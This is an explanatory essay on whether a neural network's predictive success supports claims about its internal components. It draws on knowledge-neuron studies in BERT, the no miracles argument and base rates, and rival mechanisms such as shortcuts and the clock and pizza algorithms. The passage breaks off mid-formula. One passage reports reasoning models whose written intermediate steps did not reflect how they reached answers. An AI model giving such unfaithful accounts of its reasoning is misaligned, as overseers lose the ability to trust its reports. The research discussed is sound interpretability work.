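# Does a model's predictive success justify trust in its internal mechanisms?

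## Predictive success, internal components and what it means to trust them

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a sentence or a picture, into an output through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. The numbers used in those steps are set by a training procedure rather than by a programmer. The procedure adjusts them until the outputs fit a very large set of examples. Neural networks can play Go at a superhuman level, predict how proteins fold and answer questions in ordinary language, but in most cases nobody can say how they do it. Researchers in the field of mechanistic interpretability try to find out by examining parts inside a trained network and intervening on them.

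Interpretability research typically finds that a certain part of a network does a certain job. If the network has a record of predicting correctly on data not used in its training, that predictive success can seem to support the finding. Philosophers of science have long debated a similar question, whether a theory's successful predictions justify belief in the unseen things it describes.

Suppose BERT, a Google language model that fills in blanks in sentences, has filled in several thousand correctly, including "The capital of Ireland is __". Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, traced the answer "Dublin" to two of the 36,864 neurons of the kind they examined. They scored each neuron by raising its activity in steps from zero to its normal level and adding up how strongly the probability of the right answer responded. Then they kept the high-scoring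 neurons that recurred across different wordings of the same fact. This left about four neurons per fact across 27,738 facts, partly because they adjusted the cut-off until the average fell between two and five. Setting a fact's neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activity raised it by 31%. A reader could easily conclude from these results that two neurons "store" the fact that Dublin is the capital of Ireland.

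The thousands of correct answers give only limited support to that claim. They show that something inside the network dependably produces the answer "Dublin" for Ireland, but they would have been just as correct if the computation were spread over two thousand neurons or happened elsewhere in the network. The evidence for these two neurons came from changing them and watching the output. *The Evaluation Trap* (2026) makes the point more generally, saying that a benchmark, meaning a standard set of test questions, fails to discriminate if a system without the mechanism in question can pass it.

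### What is inside a network

A network contains two kinds of numbers, weights and activations. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every input. The network computes the activations anew for each input by multiplying and adding with the weights. It does this in layers, each of which takes the previous layer's activations as input.

BERT and nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a list of numbers, a vector, which in BERT has 768 entries. As the vector passes up through the layers, each layer adds something to it. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write one layer, leaving out a rescaling step, as

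h′ = h + Attn(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

where h is the stream on entering the layer and h″ is the stream on leaving it. Attn stands for the layer's attention heads. Each head reads the stream at several token positions and carries information from one position to another, for instance from "Ireland" to the blank. MLP stands for multi-layer perceptron, a block that works on each position separately and contains the neurons of the Dublin claim. In the standard design, a neuron with number i computes an activation

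aᵢ = σ(wᵢ·h′ + bᵢ)

and adds aᵢvᵢ to the stream. The weights wᵢ and bᵢ determine which patterns in the stream excite the neuron, σ is a fixed function that bends the result (often by cutting off negative values), and vᵢ is the vector that the neuron writes when active. It is easy to see why people compare this to a memory: wᵢ looks like the label on a drawer and vᵢ like its contents.

After the last layer, the model converts the stream into a score for every possible next token. The margin is the score of the correct answer minus the score of a chosen alternative. It is a more sensitive measure than whether the answer is right or wrong, because it can shrink considerably before the answer changes.

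A component is any part that someone singles out for study, such as a neuron, an attention head, a layer, a direction in activation space or a set of weights. A mechanism is a set of components and the way they interact to produce some behaviour. The Dublin claim is about components and includes very little about how they interact.

### Why training leaves the method free

During training, the procedure compares the model's output with the right answer, computes the error, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. In ordinary training, nothing in that calculation refers to which component did what. Barez and colleagues write that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn".

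Two networks can give the same output for every input and still have different hidden activations. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, studied networks with two layers of weights and no nonlinear function between them, so that an input x produces hidden activations W₁x and output W₂W₁x. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ leaves every output unchanged, since W₂Q⁻¹QW₁ = W₂W₁, but changes the hidden activations to QW₁x. For a task of placing items in a hierarchy, they picked weights that solved it perfectly and whose hidden activations, when plotted, formed the shape of an elephant. Requiring low error on new data did not rule out such solutions. Requiring tolerance to small random errors in the weights did, because networks with that tolerance had to use activations that reflect the structure of the task. Correct outputs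 alone therefore don't show whether a network's activations reflect that structure.

Trained language models with similar accuracy can also differ internally. In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined ten training runs of one small model, Pythia-160m, that differed only in the random seed. The task was to continue sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the answer is Mary. All ten runs got between 91% and 99% right. They then looked for the smallest set of attention heads that carries the answer, meaning that if those heads' outputs are replaced with their outputs on a different sentence, the model gives that other sentence's answer more than 90% of the time. One head was enough in two of the runs, four runs needed two heads, and three needed three. The smallest set they found in the remaining run had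 five. These counts depend on the 90% threshold, and a one-head and a two-head network might be doing the same computation, divided differently. Even without a threshold, though, the runs differed widely. The best single head carried the answer on 99.4% of sentences in one run and on 23.6% in another.

Models with similar accuracy can still give different answers, and a longer test can find some of these differences. *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) reports pairs of networks with different training histories whose accuracies differed by an average of 0.25 percentage points, and which still disagreed on 2.74% of individual cases. But *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) describes networks whose internal differences even a complete test would not reveal. Each network takes a pixel's position as input and outputs its colour, so one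 can check every input. Two of them draw the same skull. In one, the skull's symmetry is visible in the internal activations. The other, which was trained conventionally, has separate and tangled pathways for the left and right sides.

Networks of this kind are "not decomposed", which means that engineers build and train them as a whole, without labelling the parts by function. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, separate the architecture that programmers specify in advance (how many layers, how many neurons in each, how they connect) from the structure that emerges in training. In a payroll program, the routine that computes tax does so because someone wrote it to. In BERT, one of the Dublin pair, programmers specified the position of neuron 2,141 in layer 9 but not its function. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of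 Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, sum up the difference: "Neural networks aren't built; they're grown". Any account of what a neuron does comes from an investigator afterwards, and it can be wrong.

### Four claims that go by the name of trust

Someone who says they trust a mechanism may have any of these in mind:

1. Reliability: the model's outputs are right on cases like those tested.
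2. Contribution: this component affects those outputs.
3. Job: this component does the specific thing that someone has described, such as storing the fact that Dublin is Ireland's capital.
4. Tracking: this component follows something real in the world, and will go on following it when conditions change.

A record of correct predictions is direct evidence that a model is reliable. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare a model that people believe only because of this record to an oracle, since people accept its next answer because it has been right before and not because of its reasoning. That is enough for many purposes. But it is a mistake to treat evidence of reliability as evidence for further claims, such as claims about the model's internal mechanisms.

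An experiment with questions about capitals shows all three gaps. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) gave a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, ten such questions with two options each. Zeroing (ablating) twelve random neurons left the margin between the two options almost unchanged, so those neurons contributed almost nothing even though the model was reliable. Zeroing twelve neurons that Yavuz had selected for their effect cut the margin by 27%, and by 24% on ten new questions, so their contribution is real. But they don't seem to store the capitals, because the margin stayed the same when Yavuz gave them the activations they had on other capital questions. Their activations hardly vary between questions. A typical neuron had a magnitude of 2.53 and deviated from its average by 0.12. The same neuron was also the strongest for all ten questions, which would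 be odd if it stored a particular capital. The model seems to need a steady signal from these neurons, but nothing in the results suggests that the signal carries information about any particular capital.

No experiment is needed to show the last gap. Myanmar moved its seat of government from Yangon to Naypyidaw in 2005. A model trained only on text from before the move could contain a component that stores "Yangon", exactly as described, but that information would now be out of date.

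Yavuz's experiment on capitals is small and covers one model and only the final position in the prompt. It doesn't rule out that other neurons store the capitals. But it shows that a group of neurons can pass the usual comparison with random neurons even when no evidence supports the function people would naturally assign to the group.

The evidence for the Dublin neurons is stronger. Dai and colleagues found that a fact's neurons were far more active on sentences that expressed the fact (0.485 on average) than on sentences that only mentioned its subject (0.019), and that facts about different relations shared almost no neurons. There is little doubt that these neurons contribute to the model's answers, but their contribution is partial. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports that changing them shifts the probabilities of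 answers but has only a limited effect on which answer ranks first.

Their main objection is to the claim that MLPs store facts. Using the same search, they traced the grammatical number of words such as "this" and "those", which is not a fact about the world, to just two neurons. They also tested a related method that rewrites MLP weights in order to change a fact. If an edit changes what the model holds about Canada's capital, it should also change the answer when the question is reversed, and an edit about toothache should carry over to "tooth pain". The edits failed both tests. Niu and colleagues call the storage thesis "at best, an oversimplification" and argue that the MLP weights contain patterns of token expression. Other researchers have not given up the thesis. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026), for example, still counts the editing studies as strong evidence that language models keep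 facts in MLPs.

Much of this disagreement is about what "stores" means. A table that leads from Canada to Ottawa but not from Ottawa to Canada stores something in a sense, but it is a poor candidate for knowledge. Before anyone can test the claim about a component's job, its proponent has to say whether "stores" means this kind of table or knowledge, and what should happen to the model's answers if the claim is true.

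Researchers still make claims about small groups of neurons, now in much larger models. Yavuz describes a 2026 demonstration by the company Goodfire in which removing 18 neurons from Qwen3-32B changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from Scar to Simba, while removing 18 random neurons did not. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that MLP neurons describe a model's computation about as sparsely as the units extracted by sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that split activations into more interpretable pieces. This finding gives researchers more reason to work with neurons directly, which makes it more important to know what conclusions a demonstration like Goodfire's supports.

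What a component tracks is harder to establish than what job it does, because tracking depends on the world as well as the network. An accurate model may rely only weakly on whatever drives the outcome it predicts. Xie (2026), in *Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?*, simulated players who repeatedly chose among four options with drifting payoffs, so the true rule behind their choices was known. In one version, the rule depended on past rewards, with no built-in habit of repeating or avoiding the last choice. A fine-tuned LLaMA model predicted the choices nearly as well as the rule did, with an average error of 0.392 against 0.356. When Xie swapped in another player's rewards, the rule's error rose by 2.067 and LLaMA's by only 0.194. Past choices carry information about past rewards, so a model can predict well from the choices while relying little on the rewards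 themselves. These tests concern a whole model and its inputs, but they give reason not to assume that a "reward" component inside an accurate predictor matters to the model as much as reward mattered to the players.

The difference between tracking and a good record matters most once a model is deployed, because it then receives inputs that nobody selected for a test. Kästner and Crook point out that the space of possible inputs is usually far too big to test exhaustively. They give the example of CLIP, a model that learned to match images with text from the internet. When an apple has a paper label reading "phone" stuck on it, CLIP classifies the apple as a phone. Ordinary reliability testing had not revealed this error. Researchers who looked inside the model found neurons that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which made the error easy to explain and predict.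 Someone who studied such a neuron only on photographs without written labels could have called it a phone detector and been right on every photograph they tried.

A person judging the Dublin claim, or one like it, can start with what predictive success supports about the model as a whole. The usual argument is the no miracles argument, on which predictive success would be a miracle unless the theory or model were roughly accurate about its subject. Even if that holds, a different mechanism might predict equally well, so they check for one. Next they ask which parts of the model account for its success, choose which components to test, and remove or replace the activity of each. If a component passes, they still have to check whether another explanation fits the same results and whether the proposed mechanism holds on cases outside the record. How far to rely on the component in use depends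 on all of these answers.

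## What a model's success supports about the model as a whole

The no miracles argument began as an argument about scientific theories. Nobody has seen an electron with the naked eye, but theories about electrons predict the results of experiments very well. Scientific realists take this success as a reason to believe that the theories are approximately true and that electrons exist. J. J. C. Smart gave an early form of this argument in the 1960s. Hilary Putnam later wrote its best-known statement, that realism is "the only philosophy that doesn't make the success of science a miracle".

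As Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out, this leads to the conclusions that our best theories are approximately true and that the things they mention are real. For a neural network, the matching conclusions would be that its computation roughly follows the regularities in what it models, and that some things inside it correspond to things in the world.

Philosophers disagree about which successes count as evidence for a theory. Many give most weight to results that the theory's author did not use to build it. *Do Machine Learning Models Predict?* (Pizzochero and Ratti, 2026) gives the example of general relativity, which predicted that the Sun would bend starlight before Eddington's expedition confirmed it. If Einstein had tuned the theory until it gave the right amount of bending, the agreement would have been weaker evidence. This matters for neural networks because training means tuning a model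 until it fits the data.

### The missing base rate

Put in terms of probability, the argument for a single theory has two premises. An accurate theory is likely to succeed, and an inaccurate one is unlikely to. The realist concludes that a successful theory is probably accurate. Magnus and Callender in 2004, and Howson in 2013, objected that this doesn't follow. Write A for "the theory is accurate" and S for "the theory is successful". Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on evidence, gives

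P(A|S) = P(S|A)·P(A) / [P(S|A)·P(A) + P(S|not A)·P(not A)]

where P(A|S) is the probability that the theory is accurate given that it succeeds. The two premises cover P(S|A) and P(S|not A), but leave out P(A), the probability that the theory is accurate before anyone considers its success. Suppose accurate theories succeed 90% of the time and inaccurate ones 10%. If half of all theories are accurate, then 90% of the successful ones are. If only one theory in a hundred is accurate, the figure falls to 8%, because inaccurate theories are so numerous that they produce most of the successes. People make the same mistake when they take a positive test for a rare disease as near-proof of illness. A realist can't simply assume that P(A) is high, since that is what anti-realists deny.

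Menke in 2014, Henderson in 2017, and Dawid and Hartmann in 2018 defended a version that considers many theories at once. In principle, people can count how often the theories in a field succeed. Call this rate s, and write a for P(S|A), b for P(S|not A) and p for the share of theories that are accurate. Every success comes from an accurate theory or an inaccurate one, so

s = a·p + b·(1 − p)

and therefore

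p = (s − b) / (a − b)

The success rate is thus the missing number, and Bayes' theorem becomes P(A|S) = a·p / s. This assumes that the theory is like a random draw from its field.

The philosophers Rowbottom, Peden and Curtis-Trudel, who extended the argument to AI in 2024, work through an example with a = 0.9, b = 0.1 and s = 0.3. The share of accurate theories comes out as (0.3 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.25, and the probability that a successful theory is accurate as 0.9 × 0.25 / 0.3 = 0.75. The argument can therefore work even in a field where most theories fail. But the result depends heavily on b, as the same calculation with other values shows:

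| Chance that an inaccurate theory succeeds (b) | Implied share of accurate theories (p) | Chance that a successful theory is accurate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.98 |
| 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.43 |
| 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| 0.30 | 0 | 0 |

Raising b from 0.10 to 0.25 lowers the result in two ways. First, inaccurate theories succeed more often, so success is weaker evidence of accuracy. That alone would lower the result from 0.75 to 0.55. Second, if inaccurate theories account for more of the observed successes, there must be fewer accurate theories to begin with, which lowers the result further, to 0.23.

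b is also the hardest of these numbers to measure. To count how often inaccurate theories succeed, we need a way to recognise them other than by their failures, and realists and anti-realists don't agree on one. The repair removes a logical flaw, but the two sides can still put different values of b into the same formula.

### Why flexible models need a harder test

A neural network can fit a very wide range of data. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, explains that a network with the most common kind of activation function divides its possible inputs into regions and computes a linear function in each. Training adjusts the regions and functions until they fit the data. Freeborn cites a 2017 experiment by Zhang and colleagues, whose networks perfectly learned randomly assigned labels, which contain no regularity for a model to represent accurately. So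 a and b can both be close to 1 on the training data, in which case success there barely changes the probability of accuracy.

This is why predictive success has to mean success on data outside the training set. A network that has memorised random labels can only guess at new ones, so b is lower on new data. It is hard to say how much lower, even if we know the network's size. Zhang and colleagues found that networks large enough to memorise random labels still predicted well on new data when trained on the real labels.

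A model's success on new data is better evidence when those data differ from the training data. Pizzochero and Ratti trained a network to detect breast cancer that had spread to lymph nodes, using tissue from one Dutch hospital. They scored it by how often it ranked a random cancerous patch above a random non-cancerous one, so guessing would score 0.5. The network scored 0.98 on slides they had held back from the same hospital and 0.94 on 34,904 patches from a second hospital, which prepared and stained its slides differently. The second score is better evidence because a network that relied on how tumours look under the first hospital's stain could have scored 0.98 on the first test but would probably have done badly on the second.

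A high overall success rate can also mislead. Suppose 80% of the trained networks in some field do well on new data. If accurate networks succeed 90% of the time (a = 0.9) and inaccurate ones 25% of the time (b = 0.25), about 95% of the successful networks are accurate. But training can raise b too, because it finds any regularity that works, whether or not it relates to the intended subject. If b is 0.7, only about 56% of the successful networks are accurate.

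### The argument for AI systems

Rowbottom, Peden and Curtis-Trudel address three reasons why an argument about theories might not carry over to a network. The first is that a network contains no sentences, so nothing in it seems able to be true. They replace truth with accuracy, which comes in degrees and can apply to things that aren't statements, such as maps and physical models. For example, a pendulum with friction and a periodic push is a more accurate model of a grandfather clock's driving mechanism than a simple pendulum.

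Many philosophers also hold that nothing represents anything unless someone intends it to. Giere argued that similarity alone isn't enough, because any two things are similar in some respect, and if a model resembles a clock then the clock also resembles the model. On his view, the scientist's intention determines which similarities matter and which of the two represents the other. Rowbottom, Peden and Curtis-Trudel reply that representation requires one thing to be *about* another, which is possible without anyone's intention. The leading theories of how brain states come to be about things appeal to their causes, structure or function. No one intends a brain state to represent a face, but if it can still do so, an activation might represent something in the same way.

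The remaining problem is that nobody can find a theory inside a network. One reply is that scientific predictions never come from a theory alone. In 1846 Le Verrier inferred the existence of another planet, Neptune, from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. He used Newton's law of gravitation, estimates of the planets' masses, a simplified model of the solar system and various approximations. He also used the Titius–Bode law, a numerical rule about the spacing of planets, to assume that the new planet's orbit would be about twice as large as that of Uranus. On this view, the credit for his success goes to all of these together, so the argument from predictive success should apply to everything that produces a network's predictions.

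Their argument has the same form as before. An AI system that scientists use for prediction is likely to succeed if it represents its subject accurately, and unlikely to succeed if it doesn't. So, given how often such systems succeed, a successful one probably represents its subject accurately.

Their main example is AlphaFold2, a Google DeepMind system that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. Its first stage, the Evoformer, takes in the sequence along with evolutionarily related ones and produces two tables of numbers. One describes the related sequences, and the other describes how parts of the protein are likely to be arranged in space. A second stage turns these tables into a structure and refines it over repeated passes. At CASP14, a competition that compares predicted structures with experimentally determined ones, AlphaFold2 placed the protein's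 backbone with a median error of 0.96 ångströms, roughly the width of an atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the runner-up.

This result is what one would expect if AlphaFold2 accurately represents how sequence relates to shape, and much less likely if it systematically misrepresents that relation, for instance by violating basic geometry. Rowbottom, Peden and Curtis-Trudel find this plausible but don't put numbers on either probability, and the table above shows how much the size of b matters. They claim that the argument is as good as the standard no miracles argument and that the two "stand or fall together", but they don't claim that it is sound. Someone who finds it absurd that AlphaFold2 represents anything could therefore use this parity to reject the standard argument too.

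AlphaFold2 is also a favourable example because some of its accuracy about proteins comes from its design, whereas BERT's engineers built in nothing about capital cities. AlphaFold2's engineers used the knowledge that related proteins fold in similar ways, and they built in geometric constraints that every possible structure has to satisfy.

Even if the argument works, its conclusion is about the system as a whole, which can succeed even when some of its parts are wrong. The Titius–Bode law helped Le Verrier find Neptune, although it works for only some planets and is far from true in general. A successful network could contain components that are just as wrong. Selective realists try to identify which parts of a theory its success supports, which requires more than an argument about the whole system.

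### Whether training already explains the success

Bas van Fraassen, a leading anti-realist, gave a different explanation of why science succeeds. Scientists discard theories that fail, so it is no miracle that the ones they still use are successful. Similarly, an animal species can survive without a true picture of its predators. This reply seems to fit AI even better, because training is a selection procedure that discards weight settings that predict badly.

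The philosopher Jarrett Leplin answered with a comparison to tennis. Strict qualifying rules explain why the Wimbledon finalists, as a group, are great players, but the explanation of why a particular finalist is great lies in that player's own abilities. Rowbottom, Peden and Curtis-Trudel likewise argue that training explains how DeepMind came to have a successful system in AlphaFold2, but not why that system, with its current weights, predicts protein structures correctly. They add that it would perform just as well if it had "popped into existence fully formed on DeepMind's servers".

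This is a good answer to van Fraassen, but it proves less than a realist needs. It shows that something about the trained network explains its success, without showing that the explanation is accuracy about the intended subject. A tennis player can reach the Wimbledon final through skills that work on grass but are of little use on clay. Similarly, the network's first score in the hospital experiment could have depended on features of one laboratory's stain.

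Pizzochero and Ratti develop the selection reply in more detail. They use Roger White's distinction between prediction and accommodation. A theory accommodates a result if someone constructed the theory to give that result, and predicts it otherwise. Training selects one setting of the weights from all those the architecture allows. They argue that it selects for patterns, and that individual inputs matter only for the patterns they contain. A correct answer on a new input can therefore be accommodation, even though nobody selected the weights to get that input right. A new patch from the first hospital contains the same patterns as the training patches, so getting it right is accommodation. A patch from the second hospital is a mixed case. A correct answer on an input that shared no patterns with the training data would be a pure prediction, but it would also be luck.

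They conclude that the no miracles argument for AI faces a dilemma. If "success" requires predictions in the strict sense, AI models almost never succeed. If correct answers on unfamiliar data are enough, most successes are closer to accommodation, and model selection explains them without any miracle.

To support this, they measured how far each new input lies from the ten most similar training inputs, on a scale from 0 for identical to 1 for as different as possible. For patches from the second hospital, the median distance was 0.11 when the network was right and 0.19 when it was wrong. They repeated the test with ESM-2, Meta's protein model. They took 300 proteins added to a database in 2026, about five years after ESM-2's training data ended, and hid 15% of the amino acids in each. Where ESM-2 filled in the hidden amino acids correctly, the median distance was 0.17, so even these new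 proteins were fairly close to its training data.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the distances are between the network's own activations, and the hospital network's final answer is a simple function of those same activations. A patch that the network confidently classifies as cancerous will therefore tend to lie near training patches that it also classifies as cancerous, however unfamiliar the image is. The distance also barely changed between hospitals. When it was averaged over a thousand neighbours instead of ten, the median for correct answers was 0.18 at the first hospital and 0.19 at the second.

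The dilemma also has weaknesses. If "model selection explains it" means that training explains why the network succeeds, Leplin's answer applies. Pizzochero and Ratti also have to explain why general relativity, which builds on patterns in earlier data too, doesn't count as accommodation. They answer that Einstein relied on principles that did not come from the data, while the constraints on machine learning models are generic. But AlphaFold2's built-in geometry and evolutionary knowledge are specific to proteins, so on Pizzochero and Ratti's own account, some of its success should count as prediction.

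An important part of their objection still stands, though. Success on familiar data can't show whether a model has captured its subject or how people collected the data. They advise relying on success with data collected under different conditions, as at the two hospitals. Physical experiments on proteins and real weather can provide even stronger tests.

### Quasi-representations

Philosophers still disagree about the 2024 argument's conclusion that networks represent things. According to *Deep Neural Networks and Scientific Representation* (2026), this matters because, on the dominant view, people can learn about a subject from a model only if the model represents it. Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, argues that deep networks do represent their subjects, in the way that highly idealised models do. Ruyant, in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*,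 argues that language models represent a class of appropriate text, which their makers define, and don't directly represent the world. If that is right, BERT's correct answers support the claim that it has captured what people write about Ireland rather than the facts themselves, though the two usually agree.

Rowbottom and Curtis-Trudel (2026), in *Explaining AI's successes*, avoid this dispute by weakening the conclusion. In their version, success supports the existence of hidden "quasi-representations", things inside the network that would count as representations if they were about something. Since every representation meets this condition, the new conclusion is at least as probable as the old one. An anti-realist can accept it because it leaves open whether the network's states refer to the world. Rowbottom and Curtis-Trudel still claim only that the argument has whatever force no miracles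 reasoning has in the traditional case.

Their example is GraphCast, the weather model that Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues introduced in *GraphCast*. It takes the state of the atmosphere at two successive times, predicts the change to the next step, and then uses its output as the next input. AI World's *The forecasting problem AI has solved, and the one it hasn't* (2026) reports that in 2023 GraphCast beat the best operational forecasting system on 90% of 1,380 measures, after training only on reconstructions of past weather. Nobody gave it equations for how air moves, so it is natural to think that something inside it does a similar job.

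It is less clear what that something would be. Workshop slides from ECMWF, the European weather forecasting centre, describe a possible example. In three versions of GraphCast, the hidden layers work first on large spatial scales and then on smaller ones. This order could reflect how weather is organised or how GraphCast calculates. The slides connect it to the second explanation, in which a network makes large adjustments first and smaller ones as it approaches its answer. Someone would have to decide whether such a pattern counts as a quasi-representation of the weather at all.

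Rowbottom and Curtis-Trudel defend their argument against the charges that it is underspecified and that it is trivial. Critics might raise these charges because the result depends on how "quasi-representation" is defined. Suppose that any internal state that varies with the weather counts as one. Every successful forecaster must then have one, so b is zero and the formula gives a probability of 1. The conclusion would be certain, but it would add little to the fact that the forecasts are good. To avoid this, the definition has to exclude some ways of forecasting successfully, and the more it excludes, the higher b becomes.

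Pizzochero and Ratti suggest that quasi-representations are close to what Daniel Dennett called real patterns. Dennett's example is a picture made of 900 black and white dots. If the picture shows five evenly spaced bars, the pattern is real because it can be described far more briefly than by listing every dot. If no shorter description exists, the picture is random. On this reading, a successful network contains a compact description of regularities in its data. This is a substantive claim, because a network that had memorised its data case by case could still do well on near copies of them. But it leaves open whether the regularities belong to the weather or to the way people recorded it, and where in the network the description is.

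### Machine learning as a case for anti-realism

The success of neural networks can also count against realism. Hooker and Hooker (2017), in *Machine Learning and the Future of Realism*, describe machine learning as a source of "naked predictions", numbers with no account of what exists or how it works. Scientists used to need a theory to make predictions, so good predictions looked like evidence for theories. If a network can match those predictions without a theory, perhaps theories were never needed for them. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) similarly says that deep networks can look strongly instrumentalist, as if they were only tools for prediction. But it adds that they may contain scientifically meaningful structures that nobody supplied, such as information about protein structure in models trained only on sequences.

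Hooker and Hooker imagine Newton with a neural network and astronomical data, but without the law of gravitation. They think that if he compared the network's internal states for different planets and moons, he would probably not find the inverse square law. He would find a mass of numerical relationships that might take hundreds of pages to print. He could not understand these relationships, even though the network could use them to predict orbits.

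This thought experiment is compatible with the no miracles argument. Newton's network might represent gravity very accurately, but in a form that no human can read. So someone can accept that a network's success supports its accuracy and still have no reason to expect that a short description of one component is right. The thought experiment gives weaker support to the claim that network internals have no interpretation at all. Hooker and Hooker wrote that, in general, only the input and output layers have a meaning people can recognise. Since then, researchers have found many units that respond to recognisable things. Ayonrinde and Jaburi mention an image network that was trained only to label whole pictures but developed detectors for car windows, wheels and car bodies.

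Hooker and Hooker do not end up as anti-realists, since they think knowing what the world is made of has value in itself, beyond any use in prediction. That value is a reason to want theories, but it does not support the claim that a successful network contains one.

### From the model to an explanation of the model

Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply the no miracles argument twice. They first argue that because networks predict so well, their activations probably correspond to things in the world, so there is a real explanation of their behaviour to be found inside them. They call this ideal explanation the ur-explanation. They then apply the argument to an explanation that a researcher proposes. If that explanation successfully predicts the activations at each layer, and those activations behave like representations when researchers intervene on them, it would be a strange coincidence for the explanation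 to be far from the ur-explanation.

Requiring an explanation to match a network's activations is better than requiring it to match only the outputs. Braun and colleagues' networks gave identical outputs from different hidden activations, so an explanation of one network would fail the activation test on the other. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite an explanation of how a small network does modular (clock-face) arithmetic as one that arguably passes.

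How well a network predicts has little bearing on whether an explanation of it is correct. Zhang and colleagues' networks memorised random labels and could only guess at new ones, but a researcher might still correctly explain how the memorisation worked. A network's excellent predictions also don't make a researcher's account of it more accurate. At most, they give a reason to expect that there is something worth explaining. The evidence for the account is how well it predicts the network's activations and the effects of interventions.

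The argument about explanations needs its own base rate, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi don't supply. Suppose, as in the unfavourable example above, that correct explanations pass some test 90% of the time, wrong ones pass 25% of the time, and 30% of all proposed explanations pass. An explanation that passes then has only a 23% chance of being correct. The 25% is a concern because researchers choose among many components and often adjust an explanation until it fits, which gives wrong explanations more chances to pass. Yavuz's twelve neurons passed a comparison with random neurons, even though no evidence supported the idea that they stored capitals.

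Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge part of this problem. They note that some published explanations fit less well layer by layer, and that replacing part of the model with such an explanation noticeably changes its performance. They also say that the tests researchers run may be much too weak to show that an explanation matches the network's internal steps. The Dublin claim is not yet detailed enough to check layer by layer. It predicts that changing two neurons will shift BERT's answer, but it makes almost no predictions about the activations in the other layers.

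## Checking whether a different mechanism would predict equally well

The no miracles argument loses force when inaccurate models often succeed, but measuring how often they do is hard. Looking for a specific rival mechanism is easier. If someone can describe a different computation that would have given a network the same score, the score is no reason to prefer the mechanism they first had in mind.

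McCormick (2026), in *Position*, gives the example of miasma, the bad air that many people in the nineteenth century thought caused disease. Foul smells and stagnant water did predict outbreaks, and sanitation often improved health. But germ theory fitted the same observations, so counting more cases near swamps could not show which theory was right. Germ theory replaced miasma theory when new evidence separated the effects of foul smells from those of exposure to microbes.

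McCormick writes about mechanisms in the world, but his reasoning also applies to mechanisms inside networks. By his definition, evidence settles a question about a mechanism when the answer is the same under every mechanism compatible with the evidence and the stated assumptions, so settling a question doesn't require ruling out every rival. Both theories of disease imply that draining a foul ditch will help, so someone deciding only whether to drain it can leave the dispute open. But the theories have different implications for whether to boil clear, odourless water, so that decision depends on which one is right.

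### Shortcuts, and regularities nobody has a name for

In the early 1900s, a Berlin horse called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic, tapping out the answers with a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that the horse was reacting to tiny, unintended movements that questioners made when the taps reached the right number. If the questioner didn't know the answer, Hans usually got it wrong.

A network can predict successfully by relying on subtle features that don't generalise well beyond the training and test data. Boge (2024) calls this a Clever Hans problem in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*. Researchers also call such a feature a shortcut. Testing on held-out data does not reveal a shortcut if that data contains it too, as with the stain that one hospital used on all its slides.

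Shortcuts still turn up in recent systems. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* describes research at the Santa Fe Institute on reasoning models, language models trained to write out intermediate steps before answering. These models did very well on visual puzzles meant to test analogy, but they could do this with "surface-level 'shortcuts'". The written steps may not describe the mechanism either. Subbarao Kambhampati's lab at Arizona State University replaced a model's correct steps with wrong or irrelevant ones, and the model did just as well on a formal reasoning task. Its success on that task must therefore have come from something other than the content of the steps.

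A shortcut fails once the cue stops predicting the right answer. Boge describes the opposite case, the "Actually Smart Hans" problem, where the network's features generalise well but people can't easily recognise them and have no concept for them. His discussion of AlphaFold2 shows why this might matter in science. He quotes a staff member of Foldit, a protein-folding game, who wrote that AlphaFold had improved predictions of protein structure but hadn't directly increased our understanding of how sequence relates to structure.

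New data will not reveal a mechanism like this, because its predictions stay correct. Researchers will also leave it off their lists of rival mechanisms, because nobody has named it. For example, a "helix detector" in AlphaFold2 might actually respond to some broader property of proteins, just as a CLIP neuron that looks like a phone detector can also respond to the written word "phone".

### Clocks, pizzas and lookup tables

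Rival mechanisms are easier to study on a task that researchers understand completely, such as modular addition, in which numbers wrap around so that, on a 12-hour clock, 10 + 3 = 1. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add this way with 59 numbers. The networks usually represented each number *a* as a point on a circle, (cos *wa*, sin *wa*), where the step angle *w* is a multiple of 2π/59. The paper describes two ways to compute the sum from two such points.

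The clock algorithm adds the two angles. To do so it has to multiply coordinates, because cos(wa + wb) = cos wa·cos wb − sin wa·sin wb. It then gives each possible answer c the score

cos(w(a + b − c))

which is highest when c is the correct sum.

The pizza algorithm takes the midpoint of the two points instead. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre of the circle, so the network only needs to work out which "slice" the midpoint falls in. The score for c is

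|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

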